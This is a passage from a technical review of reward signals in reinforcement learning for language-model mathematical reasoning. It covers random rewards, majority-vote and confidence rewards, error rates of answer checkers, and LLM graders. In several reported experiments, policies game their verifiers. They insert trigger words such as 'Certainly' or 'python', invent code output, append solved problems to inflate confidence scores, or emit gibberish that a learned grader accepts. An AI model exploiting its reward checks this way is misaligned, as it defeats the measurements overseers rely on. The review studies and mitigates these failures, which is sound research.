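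In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took a copy of the model from later in mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and replaced every question in its training prompts with random tokens. When the prompts still began with an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best run with random rewards reached 68.5%. With random tokens alone, every evaluation scored between 14.5% and 23%. In the successful runs, the model cannot have learned arithmetic from random tokens and random rewards, but it could have learned to respond to the instruction more reliably. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be that superficial.

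### What can be true together

Most of these explanations concern different questions, so several can be right at once. A random reward sends the policy on a random walk. Clipping probably biases the walk towards the model's existing behaviours, though a walk without clipping can also reach a better policy. What the model gains depends on which behaviours the walk can reach: a better style of working, a more reliable answer format or, on MATH-500, recall of memorised problems. Model–task alignment and reachability are two ways of predicting whether training can find a useful behaviour.

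Clipping cannot be the only cause of the gains, because scores also rose without it. Contamination cannot be the only cause either, because Qwen improved on the Operation puzzles and OLMo improved on newly generated problems. The share of wrongly rewarded answers cannot be the only difference between models, given Mao's identical rollouts. It remains unclear how much of the original 21.4-point gain came from recall and how much from style. The probe makes a large contribution from recall plausible for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the jump from a single sentence about Python shows that style alone can raise scores considerably.

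One experiment could show whether the gains come from recall or from a better style. It would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with the original training problems, then test each trained model on MATH-500 and on equally hard versions of the same problems with new wording and new answers. Gains from recall should appear only on the originals, while gains from a better style should appear on both. Changing only the numbers would not be enough, because Shao and colleagues found that the base model keeps its accuracy when the numbers change. They also found that it stops writing code when the story changes, so the experiment would have to record how often the model writes code on both versions. Half of the runs should omit clipping while making the same number of updates, which Shao and colleagues' changes to batch size did not allow. Because one run in 16 can supply nearly all of an average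 gain, each condition would need dozens of seeds, with every result reported.

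## Rewards a model gives itself

A reward computed from the policy's own outputs, unlike a random reward, can carry some information about correctness, because a model that gives the same answer repeatedly or with high probability is more often right than one whose answers vary. Such rewards need no answer key, so they could extend reinforcement learning to problems that nobody has solved. So far they have worked best in short runs on small sets of problems.

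### Voting on the answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards agreement among a model's own responses. For each problem, the policy writes 64 responses, and the most common final answer becomes the label, even if fewer than half the responses give it. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the policy on 32 of the responses, and the updated policy generates the responses for the next step's vote.

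Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the benchmark problems themselves, without their answers. After 80 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on them rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The method also worked outside the Qwen family, raising Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so the models did more than memorise their own answers.

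Some of the gain probably came from more responses finishing within the token limit. When Zuo's group trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the easiest MATH-500 problems, its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, and accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the original responses had probably reached it. On the hardest problems the gain was only 16.8 points. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Zuo and colleagues measured 32.7% for this base model on all of MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7%. TTRL's final score of 73.0% is a gain of 40 points over the first figure and 21 over the second.

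### Right rewards from a wrong label

Suppose that three of ten rollouts share a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other six are wrong in six different ways. The vote picks the wrong answer. The table compares the resulting rewards and GRPO advantages with those from the true answer:

| Rollouts | Reward by vote | True reward | Advantage by vote | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with the same wrong answer | 1 | 0 | +1.53 | −0.33 |
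| 1 correct | 0 | 1 | −0.65 | +3.00 |
| 6 with different wrong answers | 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.33 |

Six of the ten rewards are correct even though the label is wrong, because those six answers match neither the label nor the true answer, so they would earn no reward under either. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". At the start of their AIME 2024 run, 37% of labels were correct, but 92% of rewards were. The policy's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up 16.6% of responses.

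This figure makes the method look better than it is. In the example, a verifier that never gave a reward would be right nine times out of ten and teach the policy nothing, while the vote reinforces only the wrong answer. On AIME 2024, where the base model was right about 13% of the time, never giving a reward would yield a reward accuracy of about 87%, not far below 92%.

The useful signal is more likely to come from the problems with correct labels. A policy that always gave its initial majority answer would score about 37% on AIME 2024, close to the 40.2% that TTRL reached. On AMC, however, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score to more than 20 points above its initial majority score. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels improving as the policy improves.

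### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a response for how sure the policy was while writing it. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between the policy's distribution over the next token and a uniform one:

$$u(o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(j)\big)$$

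Here $o$ is the response, $V$ the vocabulary, $U$ the uniform distribution over it and $p_t$ the policy's distribution for token $t$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. GRPO uses this number as the reward instead of the usual 1 or 0.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards and otherwise identical settings. They then tested it on competition mathematics, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

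| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| True answer | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |

In mathematics, both label-free rewards produced results close to those from rewards based on the true answers, but only self-certainty improved programming. Zhao's group suggests that self-certainty encourages the policy to reason at length before writing code. With self-certainty, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH-500. Before this training, it mostly produced gibberish when given chat-style prompts, so much of the gain may have come from learning to respond to the prompt.

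A model can also learn to inflate its confidence score. When a frozen copy of the base model computed the self-certainty, the policy learned around step 100 to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its reward while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current policy instead avoided the problem in that experiment, but the run lasted only 150 steps, according to Gupta and Joshi. They list the method's stability as an open dispute because other groups saw it collapse in longer runs.

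*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five label-free rewards and found that some fail in characteristic ways. One reward is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens with probability 0.99 each give a reward of 0.90, and a hundred give 0.37, so the policy learned to answer too briefly. Two others average a measure of certainty over the tokens, and one of these uses entropy. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the policy padded its responses with repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded more slowly.

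### Longer runs

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on about 17,000 problems. The model at first kept pace with one trained on true answers, but its benchmark scores later fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, roughly one pass through the data. He and colleagues varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

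They explain the collapse as sharpening. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. If training fully optimised the policy against the current vote, the new probability would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, a majority answer that starts at 30% would rise to 54%, 76% and 90% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. In practice, each update makes only part of this change. In a test on four single problems, the top answer's share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% in 50 steps.

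Sharpening also removes the lucky hits. Once all ten rollouts in the earlier example give the same wrong answer, all ten rewards are wrong, and because they are equal, the policy learns nothing more from that problem.

The formula treats each problem separately, but an update on one problem also affects others. He's group trained only on 32 problems for which the initial vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels were correct, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved, so correct labels cannot explain the improvement. It resembles the gains that Shao and colleagues obtained by training on deliberately incorrect labels.

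Every run lasted 600 steps, but training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that a policy can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. As evidence, they report that the policy drifted about twice as far from the base model with 512 problems as with 32. A twofold difference seems small for such different outcomes, so the explanation remains tentative.

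The starting model also matters. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, although Zuo and colleagues had found that larger models did better in runs that used far fewer problems.

### Losses behind a rising average

Average accuracy can rise while the policy gets worse at many problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL training. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were ones the models could solve at the start and then got worse at, while only 0.7% were newly learned. Most of the gain came from more reliable answers to problems the models could already solve.

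The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although 53.8% of problems degraded. Some degraded problems must still have been answered correctly at least some of the time, because the other 46.2% of problems could contribute at most 46.2 points to the final score. Qwen3-4B degraded on only 0.8% of the same problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar losses on AMC, including on problems that the initial vote had solved.

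Lin's group also measured how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next. This flip rate rises early in training, when neither right nor wrong answers dominate, and falls as one answer becomes dominant. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after the rate had fallen. Lin and colleagues therefore reduce the reward while labels are unstable, give a small reward for common minority answers, and skip some updates on problems where a contested vote has settled. With these changes, Llama averaged 29.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 24.1% with plain TTRL.

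### Occasional outside checks

According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most refinements of TTRL still depend on how often an answer appears. They may delay a collapse, but they cannot distinguish a popular wrong answer from a right one. Doing so requires information from outside the policy, though not necessarily for every response.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) check only the majority answer from each vote. Software translates the problem and that answer into a formal statement and searches for a proof, which the proof checker Lean verifies. If Lean verifies a proof, the rollouts with that answer earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Otherwise, a fallback reward penalises the majority answer and favours the more common of the remaining answers.

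In the ten-rollout example, the search should find no proof. The other seven answers all differ, so they receive equal rewards. After GRPO's normalisation, each of the three majority rollouts gets an advantage of −1.53 and each of the others gets +0.65. The correct rollout is now reinforced, but so are six wrong ones. The fallback penalises a wrong majority without identifying the right answer, and it penalises a correct majority in the same way whenever the search fails to find a proof.

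Gupta and Joshi report that this method matched training on true answers for three models, although only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. In one case, the averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40% and 35.56%. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem.

Another option is to provide correct labels for some of the problems. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the labels, but not when they chose problems at random. This may be because random labels correct fewer of the vote's errors. If the vote is wrong on 26% of problems, about the rate that one study found on MATH-500, labelling a random 20% of problems would correct about 5 of those 26 percentage points, while labelling only problems the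 vote got wrong would correct 20.

Even an inaccurate verifier can help if the method uses it cautiously. Liao and colleagues used a tool-based verifier, and only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the unapproved answers made results worse.

### When the run stops

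Whether a label-free reward looks as good as true answers depends largely on the number of training problems and the length of the run:

| Study | Training problems | Passes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 30 | 80 | AIME 2024 score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% |
| He and colleagues | 32 | 600 | No collapse in three runs |
| He and colleagues | 512 | about 38 | Collapse in all three runs |
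| He and colleagues | about 17,000 | about 4 | Collapse even with the most stable settings |

The number of passes alone predicts harm poorly, since 600 passes over 32 problems did less harm than 38 over 512. Results can also differ widely with the same model, method and benchmark. Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to raise Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500, while Lin's group, also using TTRL and starting from the same score, reached 52.1%.

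Scores rise and then fall during training, so reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a collapse. Finding that checkpoint also requires the true answers, which the method is supposed to do without. The flip rate can be computed without them, but it falls whether the policy settles on right or wrong answers. He and colleagues propose a short test run to predict how well a model will respond to ordinary reinforcement learning, based on the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. They call the test label-free, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with the true answers. A label-free result is therefore comparable with one from true answers only if both runs used the same problems and number of steps, and the stopping rule was fixed before anyone saw the benchmark scores.

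## Mathematical answer checkers and what their errors do to training

Rewarding a policy for matching the true answer still requires a program that recognises that answer in whatever form the policy writes it. These checkers often reject correct answers and occasionally accept wrong ones. Studies of how such errors affect training seem to disagree. In one, a policy learned well even though the rewards on 40% of questions were inverted, but in another, rewarding a single word ruined the policy.

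### How a checker turns text into a reward

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a response, normalises it to remove differences without mathematical meaning (such as extra spaces), and compares it with the answer key. Suppose the key has 1/2 and a response ends with 0.5 in a LaTeX box. After extraction and normalisation, 1/2 and 0.5 are still different strings. A checker that only compares strings therefore gives a reward of 0, while one that converts both to numbers gives 1. Some checkers also use algebra software, which can recognise that two formulas are equal.

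In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their value. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must be a false negative, so the test needs no human or AI judge.

| Checker | What it compares | Rewrites accepted |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | Strings | 95.2% |
| Three-stage cascade | Strings, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% |
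| Math-Verify, default setting | Parsed LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, alternative setting | Parsed plain expressions | 53.8% |

These percentages cover only the kinds of rewrite that each checker is designed for. Adding Xin's counts for the other kinds gives acceptance rates, across all 31,266 rewrites, of about 87% for the string normaliser and about 42% for the alternative Math-Verify setting. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on half of the rewrites, even though they belong to the same software library.

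The string normaliser rejected 25% of answers rewritten from fractions to decimals or the reverse. Both Math-Verify settings rejected 1/2 when a full stop followed it. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's failures, but half of its test cases involved whitespace or punctuation, and a real policy may produce such cases at a different rate.

The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. It allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. This does not affect AIME, whose answers have at most three digits.

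In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on real answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which GPT-4o had labelled for correctness. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that each checker accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected 5% to 8% of correct answers on the MATH problems, 12% to 22% on a harder set called Skywork-OR1, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. One rejected answer was 45°, where the key had π/4. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

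A higher figure comes from *TinyV* (2025), which introduces a small language model to recover correct answers that a checker has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, an audit for that paper found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. *TinyV* names ordinary words in the response or the answer key as the main cause. The figure is the share of rejected answers that were correct, whereas a false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that were rejected. A checker that rejects 10% of correct answers and all wrong ones would produce about the same figure if the policy were right 86% of the time.

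### What J measures

Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that a verifier rewards, and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. To see its effect on GRPO, suppose that a share $a$ of the rollouts in a large group is correct. The mean reward is $\rho^+ + aJ$. Subtracting it gives the average advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

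$$\text{correct: } (1-\rho^-)-(\rho^++aJ)=(1-a)J \qquad \text{wrong: } \rho^+-(\rho^++aJ)=-aJ$$

With a perfect verifier these would be $1-a$ and $-a$, so the verifier's errors multiply the average signal by $J$. A verifier that decides by coin toss has a $J$ of zero and gives no signal on average, while one with a negative $J$ pushes the policy towards wrong answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report the error rates that Cai's team measured for two verifiers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its $J$ is 0.90. A language model used as a verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its $J$ is 0.50. Given 100 correct and 100 wrong responses,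 the rule-based checker would reward about 90 correct and no wrong ones, and the language model would reward about 84 correct and 34 wrong ones. If learning speed is proportional to $J$, training with the rule-based checker takes about 12% more steps than with a perfect verifier, and training with the language model takes twice as many.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes this result, because checker errors also change that standard deviation. If half of the rollouts are correct, the language-model checker still preserves about half of the signal. If only a tenth are correct, more than three-quarters of the rewards it gives go to wrong answers, and it preserves only about a third of the signal. The rule-based checker preserves at least 90% in both cases. $J$ therefore underestimates the harm from false positives on hard problems.

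### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this reasoning into an equation for how the probability $p$ of a wrong response changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $J$ can change the direction in which $p$ moves. As long as $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, so noise affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

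To test the prediction, Rad's group trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and changed the test results at random. Each figure averages five runs of 1,410 steps, and the untrained model scored 12.8%:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
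| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but the claim that noisy runs eventually catch up remains untested because training stopped while the gaps were still open. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that similar gaps on grade-school mathematics persisted when two small Qwen2.5 models received many more rollouts per prompt. This doesn't test the claim directly either, because more rollouts make each update more precise without adding training steps. With a KL penalty, the theory doesn't predict that noisy runs catch up, because a weaker signal balances the penalty at a lower accuracy.

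In the two rows with a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The standard deviation probably explains part of this. With eight rollouts per group, as in this experiment, the average push towards correct answers on a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time is about 25% stronger when all the errors are false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite a different part of their theory, but that part predicts the opposite, because it says the error rate should fall faster late in training if there are no false negatives.

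Lv and colleagues inverted every reward on a random share of questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions inverted ($J = 0.2$), Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% inverted ($J = 0$), the policy did not learn.

In programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, also summarised by Gupta and Joshi, errors in individual rewards did more harm than errors that inverted whole groups. Inverting every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping only 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.8 compared with 0.7 when 15% of groups were inverted. GRPO's normalisation may explain the difference. If all eight rollouts for a prompt are wrong, inverting the group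 leaves the eight rewards equal, so there is no update. Flipping just one of the rewards gives that wrong rollout an advantage of +2.65.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy cannot learn to cause a random error, because nothing in its response affects whether the error occurs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, contrast this with systematic errors, which depend on some property of the problem or the response. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built one kind of error at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier. The table gives pass@1 after 500 steps:

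| Error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Reward half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Reject half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Reject correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Reward answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Reward any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Reward any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

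The untrained Qwen model scored 20.6% at the temperature used in training and 53.3% at a temperature of 0.6. The 64.3% reached with "Certainly" could therefore look like a gain of 43.7 points or 11.0 points, depending on the baseline.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repeated English words. If a checker rejects every correct answer to a problem however the policy writes it, the policy cannot avoid the error and learns nothing from that problem.

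The two trigger words had different effects because the policy behaved differently with each. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Soon nearly every response earned a reward of 1, the advantages disappeared, and learning stopped. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote code that nothing executed and made up the output, giving −33.05 instead of 79.637 for the sum above. Every such response earned a reward, so training reinforced this behaviour even though it produced wrong answers.

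Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. If $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give response $y$, then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. They calculated it for three-word phrases before training and then rewarded one phrase in each of 51 runs. Four examples show the pattern:

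| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A phrase associated with good solutions spreads through the policy's responses, and learning stops early. A phrase associated with bad solutions ruins the policy if it is common at the start, but disappears if it is rare, because correct solutions earn rewards without it. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions and never gave an answer.

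The initial error rate therefore doesn't reliably predict the outcome. In another test, Egashira's group accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but the policies did worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model stopped improving early when the verifier allowed a relative error of only 0.01%, the same tolerance as in the cascade that Xin tested.

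A trigger that worked only some of the time did less damage. When "python" earned an undeserved reward in 80% of cases, Qwen's accuracy first fell and then partly recovered. At 50%, training was almost normal. This is plausible because, if the trigger is rewarded half the time, honest solutions earn more reward on average once the policy gets more than half of the problems right. If the trigger is always rewarded, honest solutions can't earn more than it does.

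### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The word "python" was exploitable for the two base models but harmless for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote it during training. Whether an error is exploitable thus depends on the policy as well as the verifier.

Wrong answer keys are also systematic errors, but they give the model no general trick to exploit. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with wrong ones that the model itself had given. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. These losses are larger than a random-noise experiment might suggest because the wrong answers match the model's own mistakes.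 *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong label can influence training only if the policy sometimes produces that answer.

Egashira and colleagues report that the policies in Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive* still improved on the base model. This improvement is consistent with the finding by Shao's team that deliberately wrong labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 24 points, but not with the $J$ equation. If every label is wrong, correct answers never earn a reward and some wrong ones do, so $J$ is negative and the policy should collapse. The equation treats all wrong answers alike and leaves out what a policy can learn from a nearly correct solution. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of the answers first counted as wrong were correct, because the key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. An experiment that misses such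 cases will overstate how much noise training can tolerate.

Differences between models remain largely unexplained. In the experiments by Lv's group, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions inverted, where $J$ was 0.4, but Qwen2.5-7B did well at a $J$ of 0.2. In Egashira's table, random false negatives hurt OLMo more than random false positives did, and the opposite was true for Qwen. Noise can also harm abilities that the training does not target. In one of Cai's experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

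Training settings account for some of the disagreement. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports that independent random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe its training as using a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues predict that clipping makes almost no difference, but they assume that each update is very small. With a fixed number of passes, noise that only slows learning also lowers the final score, because training ends before the noisy run can catch up.

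### Correcting the update

If the error rates are known, one can correct for them. The average reward is $\rho^+$ for a wrong response and $\rho^+ + J$ for a correct one, so the corrected reward

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho^+}{J}$$

averages exactly 0 for wrong responses and 1 for correct ones. For the language-model verifier that Cai's team measured, an acceptance would count as +1.32 and a rejection as −0.67. The corrected rewards are right on average but vary more widely, and the problem gets worse as $J$ approaches zero.

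GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after normalisation. Egashira and colleagues regard the result as little more than a change in the learning rate. That would explain why the correction helps a delayed run but cannot separate rewarded mistakes from rewarded successes.

Cai's team also has a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates by sending about 10% of the answers the rule-based checker rejects to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% with artificially added false negatives, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even when given the true error rates. No one has tested either version against a false positive that a model can exploit.

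Some verifiers are more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning only from the rejections of such verifiers. For example, when language models checked their own answers to olympiad problems, nearly all the answers they rejected were wrong. But they rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers, so most mistakes would receive no penalty. Rule-based checkers for mathematics are instead more reliable when they accept, so it is mainly their rejections that need correcting.

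### A second opinion on rejected answers

*TinyV* sends answers that the rule has rejected to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step, but the false-positive rate of the added model is unknown. Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement with several second verifiers, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows each run's best checkpoint. The first two columns average six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is a test of graduate-level science:

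| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then an ordinary 1.5B reasoning model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then Huang's own fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The ordinary reasoning model added 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and increased training time by 25.7%. Huang's team then fine-tuned the same model to judge answers. Among responses that the rule had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and its acceptances were more often right. But it did worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 steps, the policy learned to output a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted as correct. The training reward rose while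 the reward from GPT-4o fell.

Fine-tuning alone cannot be the cause, since General-Verifier is also fine-tuned and showed no sign of being exploited. A third fine-tuned verifier, xVerify, gives its verdict without first writing reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's during training.

Huang and colleagues noticed the exploit because they had GPT-4o grade a sample of responses at each checkpoint. The training rewards alone would not have revealed it. An average reward of 0.59 could come from a perfect verifier and a policy that is right 59% of the time, or from Cai's language-model verifier and a policy that is right half the time. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the data available during training are not enough, in general, to detect accepted errors. They propose auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to counteract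 the verifier's mistakes. In their experiments, partial auditing reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses. The method works only if the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards errors.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier every tenth step restored most of the learning lost to "Certainly" or to near misses. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

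### Why a much better checker may add little

Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but that using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. One reason is that the rule-based checker often leaves little room for improvement. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify recognised 93.5% of correct answers, and the ordinary reasoning model recognised 96.8%. By the $J$ calculation, this difference should speed up learning by at most 4%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. The choice of verifier mattered less on DeepScaleR, probably because many of its answers are plain numbers.

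Huang's group gained 2.3 points there, more than a 4% speed-up would suggest. Choosing the best checkpoint of each run may have inflated the difference, but an average $J$ can also hide problems on which the rule never gives a reward. If the key has a binomial coefficient and the policy always writes it out as a fraction, the rule may reject every correct rollout, and $J$ on that problem is zero. A second verifier makes such problems usable for training. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that failures cluster on particular prompts, with a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors across eight rollouts for the same prompt.

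The policy can also adapt to a poor checker. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add a LaTeX box so that Math-Verify would accept their answers. Once a policy has learned the accepted format, a more tolerant checker has fewer errors left to correct. If the evaluation grader is also rule-based, it can hide the remaining benefit, because it will reject many of the unusual but correct answers that the policy learned to give with the more tolerant checker.

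## Language models as graders of answers and reasoning steps

Rule-based checkers need a short final answer that they can parse, so they cannot grade a page of medical advice or check whether the fourth step of a solution follows from the third. For these tasks, researchers use a second language model as the grader. According to Gupta and Joshi, these graders err mostly by accepting wrong responses.

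### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it is given | What it returns | Where bias enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative grader | The problem and the response, sometimes a reference answer | One score | Features that went with good responses in its training data |
| Generative judge | The problem, the response and usually a reference answer | A written verdict | The prompt, and the model's existing habits |
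| Process reward model | The problem and the solution so far | A score for each step | The step labels, and the rule that combines the scores |
| Rubric judge | The problem, the response and a list of criteria | A yes or no for each criterion | The judge's reading of each criterion, and the choice of criteria |

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the main ways to train a discriminative grader. One uses responses labelled right or wrong. Another uses pairs of responses in which annotators preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, and it minimises

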